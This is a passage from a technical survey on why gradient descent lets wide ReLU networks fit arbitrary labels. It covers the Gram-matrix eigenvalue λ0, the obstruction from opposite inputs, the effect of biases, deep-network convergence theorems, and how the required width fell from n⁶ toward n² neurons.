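Each starting prediction has mean zero and variance ½, so the expected value of ‖y − u(0)‖² is at most n(C² + ½). By Markov's inequality, ‖y − u(0)‖² is itself at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this bound gives the width n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) in the theorem. Each of the three random steps can fail with probability δ, which changes only the constant factor in the width.

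These bounds are very loose. For two inputs at 60 degrees with labels 1 and −1, and with δ set to 0.1 for each of the three steps, the proof's constants give a width of more than a billion neurons, although two neurons with well-chosen weights can fit both labels. At 1 degree, the width grows by a further factor of nearly 200 million, because the bound scales as 1/λ0⁴. Du and colleagues used only the most basic probability inequalities to keep the proof short. They expected sharper tools to reduce the width, and later proofs did reduce it.

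### Finite steps, all labels at once, and both layers

Gradient descent takes finite steps, and a single step can switch a neuron's ReLU on or off. For each input, Du and colleagues therefore separate the neurons that cannot switch if their weights move by at most R from those that might. The Gram matrix gives the exact change in the prediction due to the first group. The second group is small, and they treat its effect as a perturbation.

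The remaining difference from gradient flow is that gradient descent can overshoot. In one step, the Gram matrix reduces the squared error by a fraction of at least ηλ0, while the squared length of the change in the predictions adds back a fraction of at most η²n². The added fraction is relatively small only if η is small compared with λ0/n², which explains the step size in the theorem. The perturbation and the overshoot together cancel at most half of the reduction, so each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. Induction over the steps then replaces the argument about the first moment.

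The first two stages of the proof do not use the labels, and the later stages depend on them only through the size of the starting error. Since that error is at most ‖y‖ + ‖u(0)‖, one can choose which unlucky starts to exclude without knowing the labels. From a single random start that avoids them, gradient descent can therefore fit any of the 2ⁿ ways of assigning +1 and −1 to the inputs. If the sign of the output counts as the prediction, the functions that gradient descent can reach from this start have an empirical Rademacher complexity of 1 on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues had expected this value from their experiments, and the proof establishes it for very wide two-layer networks.

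Du and colleagues also analyze gradient flow that trains the output weights together with the weight vectors. Training both adds a second Gram matrix to the first. Because a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the addition cannot slow the fitting, and the guaranteed rate stays the same. The proof must also show that the output weights stay near ±1, which increases the required width by a logarithmic factor.

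Fixing the hidden-layer weight vectors and training only the output weights instead makes the problem convex and much easier. Benson, Damle and Townsend (2020) showed in *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* that this also reaches zero loss for any labels, at a far smaller width, when the corresponding Gram matrix is invertible. A network can therefore fit noise without training its hidden layer, although training that layer leads to a different function between the training points.

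### Why inputs that are not parallel give a positive λ0

The theorem would be of little use if λ0 were often zero. Du and colleagues assume that no two inputs are parallel, meaning that no input is a positive or negative multiple of another. Under this condition λ0 is never zero, and the proof is short.

Each input xᵢ defines a function of the weight vector w that equals xᵢ where w · xᵢ ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. Each entry of H∞ is the inner product of two of these functions, averaged over random w. H∞ is therefore singular (has a zero eigenvalue) only if some linear combination of the functions, with coefficients αᵢ not all zero, is zero for almost every w.

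The function for xᵢ jumps from 0 to xᵢ as w crosses the plane of vectors perpendicular to xᵢ, and is constant elsewhere. If no two inputs are parallel, these planes all differ, so the i-th plane contains a point that lies on none of the others. All the other functions are constant near that point, so crossing the i-th plane there changes the weighted sum by αᵢxᵢ. But the sum is zero on both sides, so αᵢ must be zero. This holds for every i, so no such combination exists and λ0 is positive.

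Some restriction on the inputs is necessary, since no function can fit different labels on identical inputs. A ReLU network without biases also cannot fit arbitrary labels on two inputs when one is a positive multiple of the other. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so f(2x) = 2f(x) for any weights. If one training image is another at twice the brightness, the network cannot output the label 1 for both.

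### Opposite inputs

A single pair of opposite inputs, x and −x, causes no problem, because H∞ for that pair has 1/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Problems arise only when a dataset contains several such pairs.

For any number z, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Applying this to every neuron gives

f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ (wᵣ · x),

which is a linear function of x, whatever the weights and however many neurons there are. In the plane, two values in different directions determine a linear function completely. With three opposite pairs, the differences at two of them therefore fix the difference at the third, and the network cannot fit labels that disagree with it.

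For example, let six inputs lie on the unit circle at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, with labels 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. The vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the vectors at 0 and 120 degrees, so the difference f(x) − f(−x) at 60 degrees must be the sum of the differences at 0 and 120 degrees. The labels require a difference of 2 at both 0 and 120 degrees, which add up to 4, but they require −2 at 60 degrees. Even classifying the points correctly would require two positive differences to add up to a negative one, so no two-layer ReLU network without biases can do it.

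The same obstruction appears in the Gram matrix. The first row of H∞ for the hexagon is 1/2, 1/6, −1/12, 0, −1/12, 1/6. Multiplying these entries by the alternating labels and summing gives zero, and the other rows also give zero. The label vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so an infinitely wide network that starts with predictions of zero never moves towards these labels.

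The jump argument shows that, for distinct inputs of length 1, λ0 is zero exactly when the dataset contains opposite pairs x and −x whose directions are linearly dependent. The functions for x and −x jump across the same plane, and the jumps cancel if the functions have weights α and −α, leaving the constant vector αx. For several pairs, these constants can add up to zero only if the directions of the pairs are linearly dependent. The directions are always dependent when there are more than d pairs in d dimensions, a case that *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) also covers.

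Benson and colleagues object to the condition that no two inputs are parallel because it rules out opposite points, which are as far apart as two points on a sphere can be and so should be easy to tell apart. Their example is the eight corners of a cube centred on the origin, which form four opposite pairs. They also point out that moving the corners slightly makes λ0 positive but can leave it arbitrarily small. Excluding parallel inputs therefore ensures that λ0 is positive but doesn't guarantee a useful speed or width.

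This weakness also affects training. The alternating labels on the hexagon are the values of cos 3θ at its corners, where θ is now the position on the circle. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved that a two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot represent any wave with an odd frequency of 3 or more on the whole circle. On a finite set of points with no opposite pairs, λ0 is positive, so the theorem guarantees a fit. But when they trained a network with 4,000 neurons on 1,001 points of the circle, 1,800 iterations barely reduced the error for these odd waves. They fit 51 points of cos 3θ exactly by training only the output weights of a network with 2,000 neurons, but the resulting function swung wildly between the points.

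### Biases remove the exception

Adding biases to the neurons solves the problem. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) notes that a neuron with a bias behaves like a neuron without one whose input has an extra constant coordinate. Replacing each input x with (x, 1) therefore extends the theorem to networks with biases.

Two such extended inputs are parallel only if they are equal, because a multiple of (x, 1) that ends in 1 must be (x, 1) itself. With biases, then, distinct inputs are never parallel once extended, so λ0 is positive even if one original input is a multiple of another, such as −x or 2x.

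If we rescale the hexagon's extended inputs to length 1 and give the biases Gaussian starting values like the other weights, the eigenvalue for the alternating labels rises from zero to about 0.068, so a wide network fits them. In Basri and colleagues' experiments on the circle, networks with biases learned odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

Biases also explain an apparent conflict with Jacot and colleagues, who use networks with biases and find that the infinite-width kernel is positive definite for any distinct inputs of length 1. St-Arnaud and colleagues find the same for fully connected ReLU networks with biases and at least two layers.

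### How small λ0 can be

The jump argument shows that λ0 is positive but gives no lower bound. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, supplied one for two-layer ReLU networks without biases in which both layers train. Let s be a distance such that no input comes closer than s to another input or to the opposite of another input. For inputs of length 1 in at least three dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of a sufficiently wide network's Gram matrix is, with high probability, at least a constant times

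s² / (1 + d · log(1/s) / log d)³.

The smallest eigenvalue is also at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. In the two-input example, the smaller eigenvalue is proportional to the angle when the angle is small, so it scales like this upper bound. For larger datasets, a gap remains between the upper bound, which scales with the distance, and the lower bound, which scales with its square.

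Earlier bounds on the smallest eigenvalue required the input dimension to grow with the number of examples. Karhadkar and colleagues remove that requirement, so their bounds also apply when the dimension is fixed. For n inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in d dimensions, they find that the smallest eigenvalue lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In five dimensions, that is between 1/n and 1/√n. The eigenvalue stays roughly constant only if the dimension grows at least as fast as log n.

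For 50,000 random points with as many coordinates as the cropped CIFAR-10 images, n^(−4/(d−1)) is about 0.98, so the number of points would hardly matter. But photographs resemble one another much more than random points do, and a few near-duplicates are enough to make λ0 small.

### What Li and Liang had already shown

Du and colleagues report that many earlier proofs about gradient descent on neural networks assumed that the inputs were Gaussian and that another network of the same kind generated the labels. The second assumption rules out random labels.

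Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, made neither assumption. They had already found the central idea of the proof, that the wider a network is, the smaller the fraction of its neurons that switch on or off during a given number of training steps. They compared the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" computed as if every neuron kept its initial on/off state. The two agree for most neurons, and the pseudo gradient stays large until the error is small, so training makes progress.

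Their main theorem shows that stochastic gradient descent reaches a low test error if each class consists of a few tight clusters that lie far from those of other classes. In a remark after the theorem, they treat every training example as its own cluster and conclude that a network can fit arbitrary labels with a width polynomial in the number of examples and in the inverse of the smallest distance between them.

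Li and Liang's theorem requires a width that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so it does not guarantee that any finite network reaches zero loss. Du and colleagues proved a theorem in which the required width does not depend on ε and the loss falls at a linear rate. Their proof is also much shorter.

Li and Liang's condition on the inputs also needed correcting. It requires only a minimum distance between clusters, and their network has no biases. The hexagon with alternating labels satisfies this condition, since neighbouring points are 1 apart, but no network of their form can classify it. Their result therefore needs either biases or a condition that excludes opposite inputs, such as the one Du and colleagues impose.

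Li and Liang proved more in other respects. They analysed stochastic gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss, both standard for classification, whereas Du and colleagues analysed the squared loss and gradient descent that uses all examples in every step. Li and Liang also gave a guarantee about performance on new inputs.

### Tests on random labels

Du and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and gave each a label from a standard Gaussian distribution, independent of the input. They then trained networks of several widths for 100 passes with a fixed step size. Consistent with the proof, the loss fell faster in wider networks, a smaller share of on/off states differed from the start, and the largest distance any weight vector moved was smaller.

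The data were favourable because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes λ0 about 1/4, or about half the highest possible value. Even so, n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 examples, so no computer could hold a network as wide as the theorem requires. The test supports the mechanism of the proof, in which few neurons switch on or off and the weights stay close to their initial values, but it cannot check the width requirement.

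E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, ran a similar test but trained both layers. They used 50 inputs from the unit sphere in 50 dimensions, labels drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 10,000 neurons. Their network has no factor 1/√m, and the size of the initial output weights takes its place. They tried six sizes, up to 10,000, and the training loss fell exponentially for all of them.

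They also proved that this happens at any initial size if the network is wide enough and the Gram matrices of both layers are invertible in the infinite-width limit. In the units used here, the required width is still of order n⁶/λ⁴, up to a logarithm, where λ is the smaller of the two layers' smallest eigenvalues. Their formula has n² in place of n⁶ because they divide their Gram matrices by n, which makes the smallest eigenvalue n times smaller, and this eigenvalue again enters to the fourth power. For 50 examples, n⁶ alone is about 16 billion, and the networks that E and colleagues trained fitted random labels with less than a millionth of that width.

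## Deep networks: the same result under a separation condition

The two-layer theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. In November 2018, three papers extended the result to deep networks. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) and *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) study ReLU networks and assume a minimum distance between inputs. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) keeps a condition on the Gram matrix and replaces the ReLU with smooth activation functions.

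D is the number of hidden layers, m is the width of each, and φ is the minimum distance between inputs. All inputs have length 1. In both ReLU papers, the last coordinate of every input is the same positive constant. This constant acts as a bias in the first layer and ensures that no two inputs are opposite.

### What each theorem assumes

The table is for networks with one output and omits constant factors and logarithms, except for log(1/ε), where ε is the target loss.

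| | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Du, Lee and colleagues, fully connected | Du, Lee and colleagues, residual | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Smooth | Smooth | ReLU |
| Loss | Squared, with extensions | Squared | Squared | Cross-entropy and similar |
| Algorithm | Full and stochastic gradient descent | Full gradient descent | Full gradient descent | Full and stochastic gradient descent |
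| Layers trained | All but the first and last | All | All | All but the last |
| Condition on inputs | Any two at least φ apart | λ > 0 | λ > 0 | Any two with different labels at least φ apart |
| Width, full gradient descent | n²⁴D¹²/φ⁸ | 2^O(D) · n⁴/λ⁴ | n⁴/(λ⁴D⁶) | n²⁶D³⁸/φ⁸ |
| Steps, full gradient descent | (n⁶D²/φ²) · log(1/ε) | 2^O(D) · (n²/λ²) · log(1/ε) | (n²/(λ²D²)) · log(1/ε) | n⁸D⁹/φ² |

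Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix for the last hidden layer's weights, and it is positive if no two inputs are parallel. In a residual network (ResNet), each layer adds a small correction to what it receives. Du, Lee and colleagues divide each correction by D, so λ contains a factor of 1/D². If the rest of λ does not depend on D, the width required for the ResNet is about n⁴D².

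The figures for Zou and colleagues follow from their lemmas and are for classifying every training example correctly with the cross-entropy loss. That loss is positive at any finite output, so as it is driven towards zero, the outputs grow without limit and the weights move ever further. The width they require therefore grows as 1/ε for a target loss ε. Correct classification is an easier goal. An average loss below 1/n of the loss at an output of zero is enough, because a single misclassified example would keep the average at or above that level.

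Du, Lee and colleagues stress that the powers of n in different columns are not directly comparable, because λ and φ measure different things and λ can shrink as n grows. But each theorem allows any labels that meet its condition, including random ones.

### Random layers keep inputs apart

Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof must first show that the untrained network keeps different inputs distinct. If two inputs became identical after several layers, no later layer could give them different labels.

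The weights of each layer start as Gaussian numbers with variance 2/m. The ReLU removes half of the squared length on average and the 2 restores it, so the vector of activations keeps a length of about 1. Angles do change. If two vectors enter a very wide layer at an angle θ, they leave it at an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

The added term is positive, so every layer brings the vectors closer together. Perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 29 after ten. For small angles the formula becomes θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π), which means that 1/θ grows by about 1/(3π) per layer. After ℓ layers, the angle is therefore about

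θ / (1 + ℓθ/(3π)).

Two inputs 1 degree apart are still 0.98 degrees apart after ten layers. The angle between two inputs stays at least half its starting value θ (in radians) until the depth reaches about 3π/θ, which is 540 layers for this pair.

This explains a condition in the separation lemmas of both ReLU papers. The lemmas require φ to be at most a constant divided by D, and under that condition the activation vectors remain about φ/2 apart in every layer. The condition excludes no dataset, since inputs at least φ apart are also at least any smaller distance apart. But in a very deep network, the proof can use a separation of at most about 1/D, even for perpendicular inputs.

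### A large loss implies a large gradient

The central step shows that the gradient of the loss is nonzero near the starting weights, except where the loss is zero. It uses only the weights of the last hidden layer. Let hᵢ be the vector that enters this layer for input i, and eᵢ the error on that example. The gradient with respect to the weight vector of neuron r is, up to a random factor from the output layer, the sum of eᵢhᵢ over the examples for which the neuron is on. The proof shows that for enough neurons these terms don't cancel.

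Let i be the example with the largest error. A neuron is borderline for i if its weighted sum wᵣ · hᵢ, which is typically about 1 in size, lies within a small multiple of φ/n of zero. About a φ/n fraction of the neurons are borderline for i, and few of these are also borderline for another example j. Because hⱼ has a component of length about φ/2 perpendicular to hᵢ, the sum for j still varies by about φ when the sum for i is close to zero. The chance that the sum for j also lands within a small multiple of φ/n of zero is therefore a small multiple of 1/n. Even with n − 1 other examples, at least half of the neurons borderline for i can be borderline for i alone.

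Now move the weight vector of such a neuron across the plane where it switches for i. The sum gains or loses the term eᵢhᵢ and nothing else changes. The sums on the two sides differ by a vector of length about |eᵢ|, so at least one of them has length |eᵢ|/2 or more. Since a random neuron is about equally likely to start on either side, on the order of mφ/n neurons have a gradient of at least |eᵢ|/2. Adding up their squares, and using the fact that the largest squared error is at least the average one, gives

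‖gradient‖² ≥ c · (mφ/n²) · loss

for some constant c > 0. The factor m appears because this network has no 1/√m in front of its output, and the step size is smaller by a factor of m to compensate.

This is a quantitative version of the jump argument that proved λ0 positive for two layers. The switching planes must now differ enough that many neurons lie near one of them and away from all the others. Any two inputs must therefore be at least φ apart, whereas for two layers they only had to be distinct.

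The errors during training depend on the weights, so the proof cannot treat them as independent of the random initialization. It instead covers all possible directions of the error vector with a fine grid and shows that the bound holds at every grid point at once. The number of grid points grows exponentially in n, but the chance of failure at each falls exponentially in mφ/n. In Zou and colleagues' version, a width of about n²/φ, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for this step.

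### Why training stays where the bound holds

The bound applies to the starting weights, but training changes them. In the two-layer proof, each neuron's weights stay close to their starting values. Du, Lee and colleagues point out that this may not hold in deeper networks, so the proofs limit the total movement of each layer's weight matrix instead.

Suppose that no layer's matrix has moved further than τ. Ignoring depth, the weighted sums of the m neurons for one input change by a vector of length at most about τ. A neuron switches only if its sum was close to zero or changed a lot. At most about m^(3/2)β neurons have sums within β of zero, and at most τ²/β² neurons have sums that change by more than β. Choosing β to make these two counts equal gives a bound of about τ^(2/3)m switched neurons. Zou and colleagues' bound is the same with an extra factor D^(4/3). The lower bound on the gradient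 still holds if fewer neurons switch for at least one of the n examples than the roughly mφ/n neurons that carry the gradient. This is true if τ is below about φ^(3/2)/(n³D²).

A large gradient does not yet ensure that a step lowers the loss. For smooth functions, a small enough step always does, because the error of the straight-line approximation shrinks as the square of the step. The ReLU's kinks break this rule. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replace it with a weaker property they call semi-smoothness. For a change V in the weights,

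new loss ≤ old loss + (gradient · V) + A‖V‖√(old loss) + B‖V‖².

The third term comes from neurons that switch. It shrinks in proportion to the step, as the useful second term does, so a smaller step size cannot make it negligible. The third term can still be small because few neurons switch. With τ^(2/3)m switched neurons per layer, the constant A is about τ^(1/3)D²√(nm), which is small when τ is small.

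The width in the table follows from comparing these terms. A gradient step of size η reduces the loss by at least about η(mφ/n²) times its current value. The gradient's length is at most about √(nm · loss), so the kinks add back at most about ητ^(1/3)D²nm times the loss. The reduction wins if

τ < φ³/(n⁹D⁶),

which is stricter than the limit needed for the gradient bound. The last term of the inequality, with B about nD²m, is harmless if η is at most about φ/(n⁴D²m). At that step size, the loss shrinks by a fraction of about φ²/(n⁶D²) per step, which gives the number of steps in the table.

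The gradient's length falls exponentially along with the loss, so the steps in each layer have a finite total length of about n³/(φ√m). Training converges before the weights leave the region if this total is below φ³/(n⁹D⁶), which requires m to be larger than about n²⁴D¹²/φ⁸.

The final power of n is large because the proof cubes the requirement on τ^(1/3) and then squares the result to solve for m, so it need not reflect how hard the labels are to fit. In the journal version of their paper, *Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-Parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, Zou and colleagues analysed the path length and the size of the region more precisely and needed less width than the other two groups.

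### The comparison with the Gram matrix

For the squared loss, the gradient bound and the eigenvalue bound are equivalent. The gradient of the loss is the sum of eᵢgᵢ, where eᵢ is the error in prediction i and gᵢ is the gradient of that prediction, so its squared length is eᵀKe. This is at least c‖e‖² for every error vector e exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least c.

The proofs use the inequality differently. Du, Lee and colleagues track the predictions, as in the two-layer proof, and show that the Gram matrix stays close to its infinite-width limit. Allen-Zhu and colleagues track the loss and don't need that limit. This lets them treat other smooth losses, even non-convex ones, for which the predictions no longer obey a nearly linear equation. They also extend the argument to convolutional and residual networks.

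Tracking the Gram matrix is harder in deep networks because each layer's expected kernel depends on the one below it. At finite width, the first layer's matrix deviates slightly from its limit, and this deviation affects every layer above. For fully connected networks, Du, Lee and colleagues can only bound its growth by a constant factor per layer, which produces the 2^O(D) in their width requirement. In their residual network, each layer multiplies the deviation by at most 1 + c/D for some constant c, so the total factor over D layers is at most (1 + c/D)^D, which never exceeds e^c. They attribute the exponential factor in the fully connected case to their analysis and suggest that the ReLU with careful initialisation may avoid it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem supports this, since it requires a width only polynomial in D.

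Smooth activations make another part of the argument easier because their gradients change gradually, so there are no switched neurons to count. For one hidden layer, this reduces the required width's dependence on n from n⁶ to n⁴.

Each condition on the inputs has a practical drawback. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, note that positivity of the deep Gram matrix is hard to check beyond two layers. The distances between inputs are easy to compute, but the minimum distance depends on a single pair, while the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix reflect the whole dataset.

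### When the minimum distance shrinks

For two-layer networks, Zou and Gu connect the two conditions by showing that λ0 is at least a constant times φ/n² if the inputs have length 1 and share a constant last coordinate. The gradient bound contains the same φ/n². Substituting the lower bound on λ0 into the two-layer theorem changes the width from n⁶/λ0⁴ to n¹⁴/φ⁴. The number of steps becomes n⁶/φ², apart from a factor of log(1/ε).

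Halving the minimum distance φ therefore multiplies the required width by 16 in the two-layer theorem and by 256 in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem. It quadruples the bound on training time in both. Zou and Gu later reduced the width required for deep networks to n⁸D¹²/φ⁴, so halving φ multiplies it by 16, as in the two-layer theorem.

Some dependence on φ is unavoidable. If two inputs are φ apart and have labels 1 and −1, any function that fits both must have an average slope of 2/φ between them. But this argument does not show that a width of 1/φ⁸ is necessary, and small networks with hand-chosen weights can fit such pairs.

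The distance φ also tends to shrink as the dataset grows. Among n random points on the sphere in d dimensions, the closest two are typically about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. On a circle this distance is about 1/n², so the factor 1/φ⁸ contributes n¹⁶ and Allen-Zhu and colleagues' width becomes n⁴⁰D¹². In five dimensions the distance is about 1/√n, and the width becomes n²⁸D¹². Even in thousands of dimensions, where φ hardly matters for random points, the factor n²⁴ alone is about 6 × 10¹¹² for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

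Zou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring separation only between inputs with different labels. In classification, two examples with the same label always push the output in the same direction, so their gradients reinforce each other even if the inputs are identical. With the squared loss, the errors on two near-duplicates can have opposite signs and cancel. The weaker condition helps with true labels, because different classes may stay a fixed distance apart however many examples one collects. It helps much less with corrupted labels, because if the labels are random signs, half of all close pairs receive different labels, and the smallest distance between differently labeled inputs is usually close to the smallest distance overall. Even one wrong label has this effect if it falls on one of two near-identical photographs.

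### What depth does to the kernel

In an infinitely wide ReLU network, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue increases with depth relative to its diagonal entries, so the greater width that the theorems require for deeper networks may not mean that depth makes fitting harder. St-Arnaud and colleagues found that the normalised kernel, whose diagonal entries are 1, approaches a constant invertible matrix as layers are added. Without hidden-layer biases, the off-diagonal entries tend to 1/4.

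This number follows from the formula for the angles. The infinite-width kernel is a sum with one term for each trained layer. Before normalisation, every term equals 1 for an input paired with itself. For two different inputs, the term for layer ℓ is the cosine of the angle between their activations entering that layer, multiplied by a factor 1 − θ/π for layer ℓ and each later layer, where θ is the angle between the activations entering the layer in question. This factor is the fraction of the neurons active for one input that are also active for the other.

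In a very deep network, the angle at layer ℓ is about 3π/ℓ whatever the starting angle, so the factor is about 1 − 3/ℓ and the cosine is close to 1. Multiplying the factors from layer ℓ to layer D gives about (ℓ/D)³, which averages 1/4 over all layers.

A matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 3/4 and one equal to (n + 3)/4, so its smallest eigenvalue is 3/4 however many inputs there are and however close together they are. Depth also makes the activation vectors more alike, but the kernel's entries are inner products of gradients, which depend on which neurons are on. When two activation vectors are at a small angle θ, their inner product is only about θ²/2 below its maximum, while the share of neurons that are on for one input and off for the other is proportional to θ. The effects of these differences multiply over the layers.

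The improvement can require hundreds of layers. For two inputs 1 degree apart, the smallest eigenvalue of the normalised kernel is about 0.006 with one hidden layer, 0.03 with ten and 0.5 with 540.

None of the three convergence proofs benefits from this, because they bound the fitting speed using only the last hidden layer. In a deep ReLU network, the activations entering this layer are nearly parallel, so the layer's normalised Gram matrix has off-diagonal entries of about 1 − 3/D and becomes singular as D grows. The improvement comes from the lower layers. Du, Lee and colleagues suggest that including every layer's Gram matrix could give a faster guaranteed rate, but expect this to complicate the proof considerably.

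An invertible kernel also does not ensure useful predictions. In the limit, every new input has the same normalised kernel value, 1/4, with every training input. Kernel regression then fits every training label, random or not, but predicts the same value for every new input. That value is the sum of the training labels divided by n + 3, which is close to their average when n is large. St-Arnaud and colleagues show how to avoid this by increasing depth at a suitable rate as the dataset grows and choosing when to stop training.

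### Where the limits of width and depth conflict

These calculations first make the network infinitely wide and then add layers, and the order matters. At finite width, each random layer changes the length of a gradient by a slightly random factor, and these fluctuations accumulate over depth. According to work by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok, which St-Arnaud and colleagues review, when the ratio of depth to width is large, the kernel's variance is large compared with its mean. The kernel then varies from one random initialization to another, and its infinite-width limit no longer describes it.

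St-Arnaud and colleagues therefore let depth grow much more slowly than width. For the pair of inputs 1 degree apart, raising the smallest eigenvalue to 0.5 takes several hundred layers, so each layer must have many more neurons than the network has layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers finite networks, but the width it requires grows with depth D as D¹², so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by 4,096.

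## How much width the theorems need

Du and colleagues' two-layer theorem requires a width of order n⁶/λ0⁴. Every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and the smallest, λ0, is at most 1/2. For 1,000 examples, the formula therefore gives at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons, without counting the constant factor or the factor that depends on the allowed failure probability.

In experiments, far fewer neurons are enough than the theorems require. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, trained two-layer networks on n = 100 random points of the unit sphere with Gaussian random labels. They varied both the number of neurons, m, and the input dimension, d, up to 25, and ran gradient descent ten times for each combination. Training began to succeed when the number of hidden-layer weights, md, slightly exceeded n. With ten input coordinates, that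 is a little over ten neurons. The boundary followed md = n even more closely with 200 examples.

Later theorems closed much of this gap, but they are easy to misread. Some state the required size in neurons and others in parameters, which differ by a factor of d in a two-layer network. Some hold for any inputs that are not parallel, others only for random inputs. Unless stated otherwise, the theorems below allow arbitrary labels, including random ones.

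### Why about n parameters are needed

With the training inputs fixed, a network maps its p parameters to a list of n predictions. For a ReLU network, this map is continuous and made of finitely many polynomial pieces, so the lists it can produce form a set of dimension at most p. If p is less than n, that set has zero volume in n-dimensional space, just as a surface has zero volume in three dimensions. Gaussian random labels fall in this set with probability zero, so no training method can fit them exactly.

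Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so one parameter per hidden neuron adds nothing to the number of linearly independent gradients. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, the largest number of linearly independent gradients a network can have is exactly its number of parameters minus its number of hidden neurons. To have linearly independent gradients for 50,000 images of the size Zhang and colleagues used, each with one real-valued label, a two-layer network with biases therefore needs at least 22 hidden neurons, and their narrowest network had 512.

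This argument does not apply to labels that are only +1 or −1, which networks with about √n very precise parameters can fit. Proofs based on an invertible Gram matrix still need at least n parameters whatever the labels are, which is about n/d neurons in a two-layer network.

### From n⁶ neurons to n⁴

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of Du and colleagues' proof and sharpened its estimates. Both proofs bound how much the Gram matrix can change when each weight vector moves up to a distance R. Du and colleagues add up the changes in all n² entries, which gives about n²R. Song and Yang instead take the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which still bounds the change in every eigenvalue but is only about nR. Weight vectors can therefore move n times as far before the proof loses its lower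 bound on the smallest eigenvalue. Since the distance they travel shrinks as 1/√m, the required width falls by a factor of n², to n⁴/λ0⁴ up to logarithmic factors.

This step adds no assumption about the data, but it requires every entry to change little at the same time. Markov's inequality controls only the average change. Song and Yang instead use Bernstein's inequality, which relies on the independence of the neurons, to show that a large change in any one entry is exponentially unlikely. This replaces the factor 1/δ³ in the width with log³(n/δ). For 1,000 examples, lowering the permitted failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the old factor by a million and the new one by about 3.4.

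### The conditions behind n² neurons

Song and Yang are better known for a bound of n² neurons, which does need conditions on the inputs. They treat the Gram matrix as an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, and apply a matrix Chernoff bound, which controls the eigenvalues of such an average directly. Two numbers describe the inputs. The first, α, limits how far a single neuron's matrix can lie from H∞. The second, θ, is chosen so that no two inputs have an inner product larger than θ/√n in size. The required width is then, up to logarithms,

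n² · α(α + θ²) / λ0⁴.

This bound is quadratic in n only if α and θ stay constant as n grows, which requires nearly perpendicular inputs. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair has a squared inner product of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which forces θ² to be at least about n/d − 1. For random inputs with n larger than d, both α and θ² are about n/d, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound becomes n⁴/d² neurons. If the inputs nearly coincide, α and θ² are both of order n and the bound is again n⁴/λ0⁴.

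### Counting parameters instead of neurons

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi obtained a different quadratic bound, in which n² counts parameters. They fix the output weights, as Du and colleagues do, but use a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU. For random inputs on the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², gradient descent fits any labels if

md ≥ C · n²

for some constant C. In neurons, this is n²/d.

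The proof follows the weight matrix as a whole instead of each neuron. Let J be the table of gradients, with one row per example, so that K = JJᵀ, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K. In the scaling with 1/√m, the argument has three steps:

- Gradient descent travels a total distance of at most about √(n/λ), because each unit of distance lowers the length of the error vector by at least about √λ.
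- With a smooth activation, moving the weights a distance s changes J by at most a constant times ‖X‖s/√m, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the table of inputs.
- K stays invertible if this change remains below a fraction of √λ, which holds if m is at least a constant times n‖X‖²/λ².

For random inputs, ‖X‖² is about n/d and λ is roughly constant, which gives the theorem. The width bound now depends on the second power of the eigenvalue instead of the fourth. Training is also faster, taking on the order of (n/d) · log(1/ε) steps to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value.

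For ReLU networks the second step fails, because neurons can switch on or off. For random inputs, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi then need n⁴/d² parameters, or n⁴/d³ neurons. If the inputs are only assumed to lie at least φ from each other and from each other's negatives, the bound rises to n⁹‖X‖⁶/φ⁴ neurons, which can be as large as n¹²/φ⁴.

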